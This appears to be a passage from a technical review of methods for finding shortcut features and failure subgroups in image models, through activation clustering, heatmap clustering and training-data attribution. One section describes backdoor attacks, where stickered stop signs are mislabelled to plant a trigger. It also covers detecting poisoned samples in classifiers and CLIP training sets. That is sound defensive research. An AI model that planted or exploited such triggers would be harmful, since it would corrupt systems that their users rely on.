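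The same training reached 89.3% accuracy for the worst group in CelebA when it used the true groups instead of clusters, so better clusters could have helped a lot. Sohoni and colleagues obtained better clusters from the activations of BiT, a network pretrained on a very large set of photographs. In one of these clusters, 93% of the images were blond men, and the worst group's accuracy rose to 87.3%. On the other datasets, clusters from the network trained on the task worked better. Those clusters describe what the network learned to separate in the photographs, whereas BiT's clusters describe variety in the photographs themselves.

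In ISIC, a dataset of skin lesion images, the task is to tell malignant from benign lesions. A brightly coloured patch appears in 48% of the benign images, and a network can use it to recognise those images as benign. The network's AUC was 0.957 overall and 0.922 without the patch images. In 70% of the training runs, the clusters also divided the benign lesions without a patch into two kinds. In one cluster, at least 77% of the images showed lesions that had needed a biopsy, compared with under 7% in every other cluster. The network's AUC on the biopsied lesions was only 0.875.

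GEORGE found these groups but didn't improve performance on them. After retraining, the AUC was 0.912 for images without patches and 0.876 for biopsied lesions. Training with the true groups didn't help either, so clustering errors don't explain the result. Lesions that doctors can't diagnose by eye may be hard to classify from a photograph.

### When a failure leaves no cluster

Sohoni and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect clusters wherever a network fails on a subgroup. The network's output depends only on its last activations, so if two subgroups of a class had identically distributed activations, the network would make errors on both at the same rate. If the error rates differ, the distributions of activations must differ too, and a larger difference in error rates requires a larger difference in activations.

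*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) is more sceptical of clustering activations to find failures. It points out that training pushes networks to ignore nuisance variables, which may include the subtle scan properties that cause the errors.

The two arguments are compatible, because the first shows only that the activations must differ somewhat, not that this difference dominates the distances between images. K-means can therefore miss a difference that a linear probe would find. Sohoni and colleagues partly address this by separately clustering the component of the activations that affects the network's decision. This could help with MURA, because the network's performance differed greatly between subgroups that k-means failed to separate.

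Even when the clusters contain the right groups, they can understate how poorly the model does on the worst one. After standard training, the worst cluster in CelebA had an accuracy of 56.7%, while the true worst group had 40.3%. On Waterbirds the figures were 76.8% and 63.3%. The cluster accuracies were higher because the clusters also included images that the model classified more accurately. They were still much closer to the worst-group accuracies than the overall accuracies were (95.7% on CelebA and 97.3% on Waterbirds), so they would have served as a warning.

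*Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that methods for training on groups usually assume developers know the groups or can approximate them, but that the patient records developers have often don't match the failures that matter clinically.

### A black box on the healthy X-rays

The drains and coloured patches were in the data from the start, so nobody could compare the same network trained with and without them. Boubekki and colleagues made this comparison with an artificial mark. They trained ResNet-50s to recognise pneumonia on chest X-rays from a single hospital. In one copy of the training set, every image without pneumonia had a small black box at a random position. They trained on each copy with and without augmentation (random alterations to the images), which gave four models.

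They then applied NAVE to blocks 3 and 4 of each model, fitting ten clusters on 200 images. The paper shows the resulting maps for two X-rays without pneumonia, each with and without a box.

For the models trained without boxes, augmentation gave more detailed maps, which separated the lungs and divided them into upper and lower parts. Adding a box changed the map of one X-ray, especially with augmentation, but not that of the other. Boubekki and colleagues suspect that this difference was due to the position of the box.

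The boxes had a strong effect on the clusters in both models trained with them. In one model the box had its own cluster, and in the other two clusters surrounded it. This is good evidence that a mark that predicts the label can become prominent in an encoder's activations. However, a box can evidently change a map even when it had no meaning during training, so the relevant measure is how much larger the change is in the models trained with boxes. That can't be estimated from two X-rays and apparently one training run per model.

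The versions of the paper give conflicting descriptions of the rest of the image. In the first, the model trained with boxes and without augmentation "does not seem to detect any other organs", apart from some of the abdomen. In the latest revision, the rest of the image is "not much affected". Both descriptions are based on visual inspection of the maps.

The map could be misleading because it has only ten clusters. If the box takes up one or two of them, only eight or nine remain for the body, and two organs could then share a colour even if the encoder's representation of them is no worse than before. The box can also affect a wide area of the map because an activation in the last block depends on a large part of the image.

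Two measurements would settle the disagreement, and both need clusters fitted only on X-rays without boxes:

- To find out whether the model separates organs, a radiologist could outline the lungs, heart and abdomen on held-out X-rays without boxes. The AMI between these regions and the clusters would show how well each of the four models separates them. A much lower score for the model trained with boxes and without augmentation would support the first version.
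- To find out whether the box disturbs the rest of the image, one could add a box to the same X-rays, assign each location to the nearest existing centroid, and count how many locations away from the box change cluster. A low count, similar to that of the models trained without boxes, would support the revision.

Both versions might be right. If a model relied entirely on the box, it might never have learned to separate the organs, and adding a box would then leave their mixed clusters unchanged.

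Both X-rays also have an annotation in the top right corner, which doesn't get its own cluster in any of the maps. If annotations are equally common on X-rays with and without pneumonia, representing them distinctly would not have helped the models detect pneumonia. But a small mark could affect a prediction without getting one of only ten clusters, so the maps don't rule out that the models use it.

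### Clustering heatmaps instead

Activation clusters describe what an encoder separates, whether or not the classifier uses it. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, start from the prediction instead. Their method, SpRAy, clusters heatmaps made by LRP, which divides a model's output for a class among the pixels of the image:

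$$\sum_p R_p=f(x).$$

Here $R_p$ is the contribution of pixel $p$ to the score $f(x)$. SpRAy computes such a heatmap for every image of a class and runs spectral clustering on the heatmaps. The eigenvalues indicate how many groups there are. A large gap after the first few suggests that the model recognises the class in several different ways.

SpRAy found four groups of heatmaps when it was applied to the horse photographs in VOC07 and a Fisher vector classifier, an older kind of image classifier that is not a neural network. One group highlighted the horse and rider, and another highlighted hurdles and other surroundings typical of riding. The other two highlighted a source tag, a line of text near the edge of the photograph, one in upright images and the other in wide images. About a fifth of the horse photographs had this tag, and nobody had noticed that it appeared mainly on horses.

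Lapuschkin and colleagues then tested whether the tag affected the prediction. Cutting it out of horse photographs greatly lowered the classifier's score for "horse", and adding it to a photograph of a Ferrari changed the prediction from "car" to "horse". Removing the tag hardly changed the output of a neural network fine-tuned on the same photographs, so that network had not come to depend on the shortcut, although it was available in the training data for both models.

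The neural network also used a shortcut. It accepted only square images, so the researchers had filled in the borders of photographs of other shapes. Around aeroplanes, this padding was mostly plain blue, like the sky. Using SpRAy, the researchers found that the network used the padding to recognise aeroplanes, which they had missed when they inspected heatmaps one at a time. Filling in the borders differently strongly affected the network's output. The shortcut came partly from how the researchers had prepared the images for training, and inspecting the original photographs would not have revealed it.

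Heatmap clusters are better evidence about a shortcut's role in the prediction, but they may depend on where the shortcut appears in the image. SpRAy split the source tag into two groups, apparently because its position differs between upright and wide images. The heatmaps for a mark at random positions, like the black box on the X-rays, might therefore be scattered over many groups. NAVE can put such boxes in one cluster wherever they are, because it compares the activations at single locations. SpRAy also needs a prediction to explain, while activation clustering works on an encoder that has no classifier yet.

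NAVE's bird cluster, which contained a watermark as well as heads and feathers, would be a good place to combine the two approaches. One could test whether the watermark affects the prediction by pasting it onto a photograph of a car, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did.

### Poisoned images

An attacker can also put a misleading mark into a training set on purpose. The trained network works normally on ordinary images but gives a wrong answer of the attacker's choice when the mark is present, which researchers call a backdoor. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho et al., 2018) uses clusters of activations to find the poisoned training images. In one example, a traffic-sign classifier's training set includes stop signs with a sticker, labelled as speed limit signs.

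They expected the activations to differ because the network recognises a real speed-limit sign by its usual features, but labels a poisoned image a speed-limit sign because it detects the features of a stop sign together with the sticker. Their procedure doesn't need a set of images known to be clean.

1. Train the network on the suspect data.
2. Run every training image through it and save the activations of the last hidden layer.
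3. Sort the activations by class.
4. Reduce each activation to 10 numbers with independent component analysis (ICA), which, unlike PCA, looks for components that are statistically independent.
5. Run k-means on each class with $K=2$.
6. Decide whether one of the two clusters is poisoned.
7. Remove or relabel the poisoned images and retrain.

With 10% of each MNIST class poisoned, activation clustering correctly classified 99.97% of the images as poisoned or clean. Clustering the raw pixels classified 58.6% correctly. On the traffic signs, activation clustering classified every image correctly, both with 15% of the class poisoned and with 33%.

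Chen and colleagues also tested classes with varied clean images, which k-means might have split into two groups instead of separating them from the poisoned images. They combined the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class and added poisoned images of 4s, 5s and 6s. The two clusters still separated poisoned from clean images with 99.9% accuracy. The separation was perfect for a class of warning signs that included pedestrian crossings, traffic lights and many other designs.

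These results resemble what Nguyen and Kornblith found with shuffled classes, where clustering recovered unrelated subclasses more easily than related ones. Labelling stop signs as speed limits also creates a class with unrelated subclasses. Chen and colleagues similarly explain that the network must still distinguish real stop signs from real speed limits, but never has to distinguish a 7 from an 8 when both have the same label. In their plots, the activations of poisoned images lie close to those of clean images from their original class.

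The method may therefore detect wrong labels more than the mark. A useful control would be to mislabel the same number of stop signs without stickers and see whether they separate equally well. The raw-pixel comparison doesn't address this possibility, because almost any trained network would separate stop signs from speed-limit signs better than raw pixels do.

The procedure assumes that poisoned and clean images separate, but *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) and *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) both report that this assumption can fail.

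### Deciding which cluster is poisoned

k-means divides a clean class in two as readily as a poisoned one, so step 6 needs a separate test. Chen and colleagues tried three.

The test for poisoning that needs the least computation compares the sizes of the clusters. In a class with 15% poisoned images, the clusters usually held 15% and 85% of the images. Clean classes split more evenly, but sometimes as unevenly as 30% and 70%. The test therefore works only if the poisoned share is known to be small.

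The silhouette score should be high when a class consists of two distinct groups. It ranged from 0.09 to 0.33 in ten poisoned classes (nine of images and one of film reviews) and from 0.07 to 0.11 in the same classes without poison. Chen and colleagues write that poisoning consistently raised the score, but for warning signs it was 0.09 with and without poison. Clustering had separated the poisoned warning signs from the clean ones perfectly, so the score can fail to reveal poison even when the clusters are correct.

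Exclusionary reclassification worked best. It removes one cluster from the training set, trains a new network on the rest, and uses that network to classify the removed images. If $l$ of them get their training-set label and $p$ get the most common other label, the score is $l/p$. The score should be high for clean images, which should mostly get their training-set label, and near zero for poisoned stop signs, which the new network should mostly classify as stop signs. Scores were at most 0.13 for poisoned clusters and at least 3.5 for clean ones, and the suggested threshold was 1.

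Exclusionary reclassification also gives the true class of the poisoned images, so the analyst can correct the labels and continue training the old network instead of training a new one. On MNIST this took 14 epochs instead of 80. The error rate on a mixture of marked and clean test images fell from about a third to between 0% and 1.6%, depending on the digit.

This test could do harm in classes like pneumothorax. If an analyst removed the patients without drains from the training set, the new network might well classify them as healthy, since even the original network missed many of them. The score would then be low, so the cluster would look poisoned, and deleting it would remove the patients most useful for training. Chen and colleagues did not test natural subgroups that resemble another class more than their own. They recommend that someone look at a cluster before acting on it, and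 suggest displaying its images as a mosaic or averaging them into one picture, but for pneumothorax that person would have to be able to read an X-ray.

### Datasets of images and captions

Activation clustering doesn't carry over easily to the web datasets that CLIP and similar models train on, because these datasets have no classes to sort the images by and the poisoned images can be extremely rare. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which poisoning 0.01% of the training set was enough to create a backdoor. At that rate, only one image in ten thousand is poisoned, and splitting the whole dataset into two clusters would not isolate those images.

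Huang and colleagues look instead at the neighbourhood of each image. They found that poisoned images have much sparser neighbourhoods in CLIP's representations than clean ones, which makes them outliers. A simple measure of this, SLOF, compares an image $q$ with its $k$ nearest neighbours:

$$SLOF_k(q)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{o\in NN_k(q)}\frac{d_k(q)}{d_k(o)}.$$

$NN_k(q)$ is the set of these neighbours, and $d_k(x)$ is the distance from an image $x$ to its own $k$-th nearest neighbour. Suppose $k=2$ and the second-nearest neighbour of $q$ is 0.6 away, while the two nearest neighbours of $q$ have their own second-nearest neighbours at 0.2 and 0.3. The ratios are $0.6/0.2=3$ and $0.6/0.3=2$, so SLOF is their average, 2.5. An image in an evenly filled region would score about 1.

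A refinement called DAO accounts for the fact that the same ratio of distances reflects a larger difference in density when the space has more dimensions. If the images near $q$ vary in four independent ways, the number of images within a given distance grows with the fourth power of that distance. DAO therefore raises each ratio to the power of the estimated local dimension. In the example, with four dimensions around both neighbours, the ratios become 81 and 16, which average 48.5.

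Huang and colleagues report that general outlier detectors, including older and simpler ones, identified poisoned images accurately, but detectors designed for supervised training could fail. SLOF and DAO improved on the simpler detectors. With four A100 GPUs, they could search CC3M, about three million captioned images, in 15 minutes.

Poisoned images form a compact second cluster in Chen and colleagues' experiments but are isolated points here, and one plausible reason is that they are rarer. If the detector looks for neighbours in a sample of a few thousand images, the sample will seldom contain a second poisoned image, and a poisoned image's nearest neighbours will be clean images some distance away. In a class with 15% poison, most poisoned images would have each other as neighbours, and a detector of isolated points might miss them. The right method therefore depends on how common the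 mark is, which an analyst usually doesn't know in advance.

The search also turned up a backdoor that was already in CC3M and that no one had planted deliberately. Huang and colleagues found that a popular model released by OpenCLIP had learned it. Methods designed to find deliberate marks can evidently find accidental ones too, at least when these are rare and unusual. The source tag on a fifth of the horse photographs might be too common to make those images outliers.

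Legitimate images can also be outliers. A photograph of a rare animal or an uncommon medical condition may have few close neighbours, and automatically removing the highest-scoring images could make the model worse at recognising it. As with untreated pneumothoraces, the score can be used to choose images for inspection, but someone still has to inspect them.

Other recent methods begin with a trained model, which helps when the training set isn't available. *Assimilation Matters* (2025) proposes detecting backdoors in the vision-language model itself instead of in individual samples. *Robust Defense Strategies for Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) compares the objects a poisoned CLIP recognises in an image with those found by a separate segmentation model. A mismatch may point to a hidden mark. The method then cuts out the regions and runs each through CLIP again, which could show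 where the mark is. This works only if the segmentation model hasn't learned the same shortcut, but two models trained on overlapping sets of web images might share one.

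## Tracing a cluster to the training examples behind it

Poisoned images are easy to trace because an analyst can delete the images in the suspected cluster, retrain the network and check whether the backdoor is gone. Most clusters have no such obvious source. The training patches nearest a centroid are typical of the cluster but need not have caused it. A photograph that the network never trained on can't have caused the cluster, yet it can lie closer to the centroid than any training image.

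### Removing the nearest examples

Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, analyse a model small enough to retrain by hand, and a few invented numbers turn it into a clustering example. Each image has two features, a feather texture of strength $x_1$ and a watermark of strength $x_2$. The model predicts $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, and the correct answer is $x_1+x_2$. Ridge regression chooses the weights by minimising the squared error plus a penalty, of size $\lambda$, on large weights. If no training image has both features, the result is

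$$w_1=\frac{S}{S+\lambda},\qquad w_2=\frac{c^2}{c^2+\lambda},$$

where $S$ is the sum of $x_1^2$ over the training images and $c$ is the strength of the watermark in the only image that has one. Let the pair $(w_1x_1,\,w_2x_2)$ be an image's activation.

Suppose $\lambda=1$ and the training set has ten feather images of strength 1, ninety of strength 2, and one watermark image of strength 1. Then $S=370$ for feathers. Held-out images with feathers of strength 1 map to (0.997, 0), images with the same watermark to (0, 0.5), and plain images to (0, 0), forming three clusters. The training images nearest the centroid of the feather cluster are the ten feather images of strength 1.

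| Images removed before retraining | $w_1$ | $w_2$ | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.997 | 0.5 | Three |
| The ten nearest feather images | 0.997 | 0.5 | Three, in the same places |
| The other ninety feather images | 0.909 | 0.5 | Three, slightly closer together |
| All hundred feather images | 0 | 0.5 | Feather images merge with plain ones |
| The watermark image | 0.997 | 0 | Watermarked images merge with plain ones |

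Either the ten nearest images or the other ninety could have taught the model about feathers, so removing either group leaves the cluster in place. The watermark cluster, however, was caused by its nearest training image. A display of nearest images would look equally convincing in both cases.

Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, compared nearness with influence in CLIP models trained on captioned photographs from COCO. They chose 100 held-out pairs of photograph and caption. For each pair, they removed 400 training examples, less than 0.5% of the training set, and retrained the model ten times. The cosine similarity between the photograph and its caption fell by 0.11 when they removed the pair's 400 nearest neighbours, and by 0.36 when they removed the 400 examples that TRAK ranked highest. In one case the nearest neighbour, a picture of a polar bear, had a negative TRAK score,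 meaning that it probably made the pair harder to learn. Nearness is therefore a weak guide to influence. The experiment tested single pairs, though, and the members of a cluster may each depend on different examples.

### Estimating the effect of retraining

Data attribution asks how a model's output would change if some of its training examples were removed. Let $f(x;S)$ be some output for image $x$ after training on the set $S$, such as the network's confidence in the correct class. The effect of a group $R$ of training examples is the average of $f(x;S)-f(x;S\setminus R)$ over many training runs, because changing the random seed alone can change the output. *MAGIC* (2025) describes the goal as an explicit function that predicts a model's behaviour from the choice of training data. Retraining for every possible group would take too much computation, so researchers use estimates that require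 less.

Influence functions need no retraining. They use the trained network's gradients and the curvature of its loss to estimate how the weights would shift if one training example counted slightly more, and how that shift would change the output. The method works well for linear models but often poorly for deep networks.

Datamodels learn from actual retraining. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, trained 300,000 small ResNets on random halves of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. For each test image they recorded the margin, which is the network's score for the correct class minus its highest score for a wrong one. They then fitted a linear formula that predicts the margin from the list of training images in the half:

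$$f(x;S')\approx\theta_0+\sum_{i}\theta_i\,\mathbb{1}[z_i\in S'].$$

The indicator is 1 if training image $z_i$ is in $S'$ and 0 otherwise, so $\theta_i$ estimates how much that image raises the margin for $x$. A penalty during fitting sets many weights to zero. If three images have weights of 0.4, 0.3 and −0.1, removing all three should lower the margin by 0.6.

This simple formula predicts the behavior of real networks surprisingly well. When Ilyas and colleagues removed chosen groups of 10 to 1,280 images and retrained, the predicted and actual changes correlated at 0.96. They also found that for about half of CIFAR-10's test images, removing 200 to 250 training images chosen for that purpose could cause a misclassification. Flipping the most fragile fifth of predictions required removing about 40 images, compared with more than 600 for the best alternative method they tried. The alternatives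 included removing the training images closest to the test image in a pretrained network's representation.

TRAK, a method by Park and colleagues, is designed to make similar predictions with about a hundred trained networks or fewer. It approximates a network by a linear classifier whose inputs are the network's gradients, compressed by a random projection. TRAK then applies a standard formula for the effect of leaving one example out of such a classifier, averages the results over networks trained on random parts of the data, and sets small scores to zero. With 100 networks on CIFAR-10, its predictions for random halves of the training set had a rank correlation of about 0.36 with the real outputs. This is useful, but many images could still be misranked.

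Adding up the effects of single examples also goes wrong when many examples provide the same information. In the feather example, the effects of removing each of the hundred images separately lower $w_1$ by a total of 0.003, while removing all hundred at once lowers it by 0.997. A datamodel fitted on random halves would hardly do better, because almost every half still contains dozens of feather images. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek, 2026) instead scores whole subsets by how much removing them raises the uncertainty about a test image. A subset's score need not be the sum of its members' scores, and the method favours diverse subsets.

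### Two training procedures, one set of images

*ModelDiff* (Shah, Park and colleagues, 2022) uses datamodels to compare two training procedures that share a training set. It compares which training images the resulting models' predictions depend on, whereas RDX compares two encoders by the distances between images.

1. It computes a datamodel for every test image under each procedure and scales the list of weights to length 1. Call the two lists $\theta^{(1)}$ and $\theta^{(2)}$.
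2. It subtracts the part that the two procedures share, which leaves the residual $\theta^{(1)}-(\theta^{(1)}\cdot\theta^{(2)})\,\theta^{(2)}$.
3. It runs PCA on the residuals of all the test images. Each component is a weighted combination of training images that matters mainly under the first procedure.
4. It displays the test images whose residuals best match a component, and a person guesses what they have in common.
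5. The person adds that feature to other images and measures how much the predictions of each kind of network change.

Each position in a datamodel refers to the same training image under both training procedures, so datamodels can be compared directly, whereas the activations of two encoders must first be aligned. Datamodels also describe many training runs at once, so the comparison doesn't depend on the random seed of a single run.

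Shah and colleagues compared training on the living-17 benchmark with and without augmentation, on Waterbirds with and without pretraining on ImageNet, and on CIFAR-10 with two settings of the optimiser. The table gives the average change in confidence after they added each feature.

| Feature added | Class | First procedure | Second procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spider web | Spider | Augmentation: +11% | No augmentation: +1% |
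| Yellow polka dots | Salamander | Augmentation: +14% | No augmentation: +2% |
| Yellow square | Land bird | Pretraining: a decrease | No pretraining: +12% |
| Human face | Land bird | Pretraining: up to +4% | No pretraining: no significant change |
| Black-and-white patch | Dog | Low learning rate, large batches: +14% | High learning rate, small batches: +9% |
| Two rectangles | Truck | Low learning rate, large batches: +7% | High learning rate, small batches: +2% |

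The directions of these changes are more reliable than their sizes. For example, the paper gives the spider web increase as 11%, 13% and 15% in different places. Still, the last step makes this stronger evidence than images alone, because it tests the guess on the networks themselves and would show if it were wrong.

Random-crop augmentation may have strengthened the link between webs and spiders, because a crop that misses the spider can still contain plenty of web and keeps the label "spider". The pretraining result is harder to interpret because the pretrained networks reached 89.1% accuracy and the others only 63.9%. The others may have relied on colour simply because they had not learned to recognise birds well. Stopping the pretrained networks early, at a similar accuracy, would have made a fairer comparison.

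ModelDiff identifies training images that one of two procedures made more use of than the other. It doesn't identify images that caused the difference between the procedures, since both used every training image.

### Which part of the training image

Even a correct list of influential images does not show what the network learned from them. A photograph of a bird on a branch may matter because of the bird, the branch or a watermark in the corner. Training Feature Attribution, a method from Bacha and George, marks the regions of a training image that influenced a particular test prediction.

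The method computes the gradient of the loss for the test image and for the training image, which shows how the network's weights should change to lower the loss on each. The influence score is the cosine similarity between these two gradients. It is high if a training step on one image would also lower the loss on the other. The method then computes how a small change to each pixel of the training image would affect the score, and displays the result as a heatmap. The heatmap depends on the test image. For a training photograph of a person with a dog, it marks the person when the test image shows a person and the dog when it shows a dog.

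In the most persuasive example, Bacha and George added a red square to the training images of sheep, then fine-tuned a ResNet-18 to tell sheep from cows. The network often mistook sheep without the square for cows. Applied to one of these mistakes, Grad-CAM highlighted the sheep; it couldn't have highlighted the square, which wasn't in the test image. Using Training Feature Attribution, they found that the most influential training images were sheep with the square, and the method's heatmaps marked the square. A network can therefore make an error because a shortcut feature is missing from the test image, and in that case the feature is visible only in the training images.

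Bacha and George also tested the heatmaps on CIFAR-10. They kept only the highest-ranked pixels of an influential image, replaced the rest with the dataset's average, and trained the network on the result for one step. Keeping the top-ranked 20% of pixels lowered the loss on the test image by 0.078, while keeping a random 20% raised it by 0.083. The advantage over random pixels was statistically significant when they kept from 10% to 60% of the image. This test, which they call retraining, is much closer to what the score already calculates than to a full training run without those pixels, because it adds only a single step.

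Their choice of influence score is also open to doubt. They preferred gradient similarity to influence functions partly because it picks examples that make sense to people, while influence functions often pick mislabelled or unusual images. But an unusual image may have had a large influence, and a method that favours plausible examples risks the same mistake as a display of nearest patches. Park and colleagues found that a related measure of gradient similarity barely correlated with datamodel weights (0.03, compared with 0.26 for TRAK).

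### Removing the sources of a concept

All these methods explain a prediction. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) likewise defines data attribution for a model's output on a test input, and a cluster is not an output. Data attribution also tends to assume that few examples are responsible for a behaviour compared with the size of the whole training set, which *LMD3* (2024), a paper on language models, states explicitly.

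In *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data*, Konz, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) tested that assumption for concepts inside a vision model. They trained ResNet-18s on a random tenth of ImageNet, about 128,000 photographs, and studied two concepts. The first, "snakes", covered ImageNet's 17 snake classes. The second, "high-low frequencies", covered images in which fine detail borders a smooth area, such as fur against a plain background.

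1. They trained 20 copies of the network with different seeds.
2. They froze each copy up to a chosen layer and trained a linear probe to separate images of the concept from other images. The direction at right angles to the probe's boundary represents the concept.
3. They treated the frozen layers and the probe as one classifier, used TRAK to score every training image of the original network, and averaged the scores over the validation images.
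4. They removed the 100, 1,000 or 10,000 highest-scoring images, retrained the networks from the start, and trained new probes on the same labelled examples as before.

In the deeper layers, the top images for the snake concept showed whole snakes, while in an early layer they showed snake-like textures. The top images for the other concept included pomegranate seeds on a flat background and the stitching of a baseball.

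Even with the top 10,000 images removed, the new probes were as accurate as the old ones in the layer where both concepts had been easiest to detect. The same was true of probes that could use only a few of the layer's numbers. Konz and colleagues conclude that a concept's sources are spread over many images. The scores also suggest this, since most images of a concept scored about equally.

The 10,000 removed images made up about 8% of the training set and were more than four times as numerous as its snake photographs (roughly 2,200). But Konz and colleagues don't report how many of the removed images showed snakes. If nearly all the snake photographs were removed, the network must have learned to distinguish snakes largely from pictures of other things. The result is much less surprising if most of them stayed, and a poor ranking by TRAK may then explain it.

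The study also doesn't establish how far the accuracy could have fallen. A network trained without any snakes, or an untrained one, would have provided a lower limit. The validation set for high-low frequencies had only 20 images, so the measurement could not show a change smaller than five percentage points. Konz and colleagues acknowledge that most photographs in the training set might teach this concept, since it may require little more than detecting boundaries.

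The new probes also learned from labelled snake images that the retrained network might never have seen. Like any probe, they could succeed even if the activations for snakes were no longer close enough together to form a cluster.

The result is compatible with that of Ilyas and colleagues, who could overturn many predictions by removing a few hundred training images. They chose those images separately for each photograph, while a probe's accuracy averages over many photographs. Similarly, a small removal could move a borderline photograph into another cluster without much changing the cluster it left.

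### A concept in a gorilla model

There are still few methods that attribute concepts to training data. *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* (Nolting, Schild and colleagues, 2026) presents one, and cites a study by Konz and colleagues, then three years old, as the closest to its own. Nolting and colleagues fine-tuned a DINOv3 encoder to recognise individual gorillas, using a loss that pulls images of the same gorilla together and pushes images of different gorillas apart. The training used no labels for sex or age, but a linear probe could still tell the sex of gorillas that the model had never seen, with an AUC of up to 0.91.

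Nolting and colleagues traced this probe to its training images in two ways. First, they expressed its output as a sum of contributions, one from each image. Blackbacks, which are maturing males that look much like adult females, were four times as common among the largest contributors as in the dataset. Fully grown males and typical females contributed comparatively little because they lay far from the boundary. An analyst who looked at the images nearest the average male and the average female would probably have seen few of the gorillas that most influenced the boundary.

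They then refitted the probe repeatedly, each time leaving out all the images of one gorilla. Leaving out any one gorilla changed the AUC by at most 0.016, and leaving out some of the large contributors improved it. An image can therefore contribute a lot to a concept's direction without being necessary for it, just as no single feather image was necessary in the worked example.

However, Nolting and colleagues retrained only the probe and left the encoder unchanged. Sex was also about as easy to detect in DINOv3 before the fine-tuning, so the encoder must have learned the relevant features mostly from its original training images. The study did not examine those images. Its attributions therefore explain where the probe's boundary came from but not why the encoder separates males from females.

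### From concepts to clusters

Neither study attributes a cluster to training examples, but their tools could be adapted to do so. An analyst could take the held-out photographs that formed a cluster, retrain the network on random halves of the training set, and calculate those photographs' average silhouette score after each run. Fitting a datamodel requires only one number per trained network, so this score could replace the margin. If the network learns the feature from hundreds of images, though, the score will barely vary between halves, and the datamodel will have almost no signal to fit.

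Removing whole groups of images would then be more informative. The analyst would delete the images suspected of causing the cluster, retrain the network, and look for a matching cluster among the same held-out photographs. The analyst would also need to compare the result with networks retrained on the full training set and with networks retrained after removing the same number of random images. Nguyen and Kornblith's separate training runs often produced very different clusters from identical data, so a cluster that disappears after a removal might have disappeared anyway.

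Ilyas and colleagues cluster test images by their datamodel weights instead of their activations, so two photographs are close if their predictions depend on the same training images. They report that the weights cluster well and reveal groups whose dependence on the training data they could verify. Each group comes with a list of training images that are its likely sources, which activation clusters lack. But the weights describe the predictions of thousands of classifiers, not the activations of any one encoder. They also depend on a margin for the correct class, which an encoder trained without labels, such as DINO, doesn't have.
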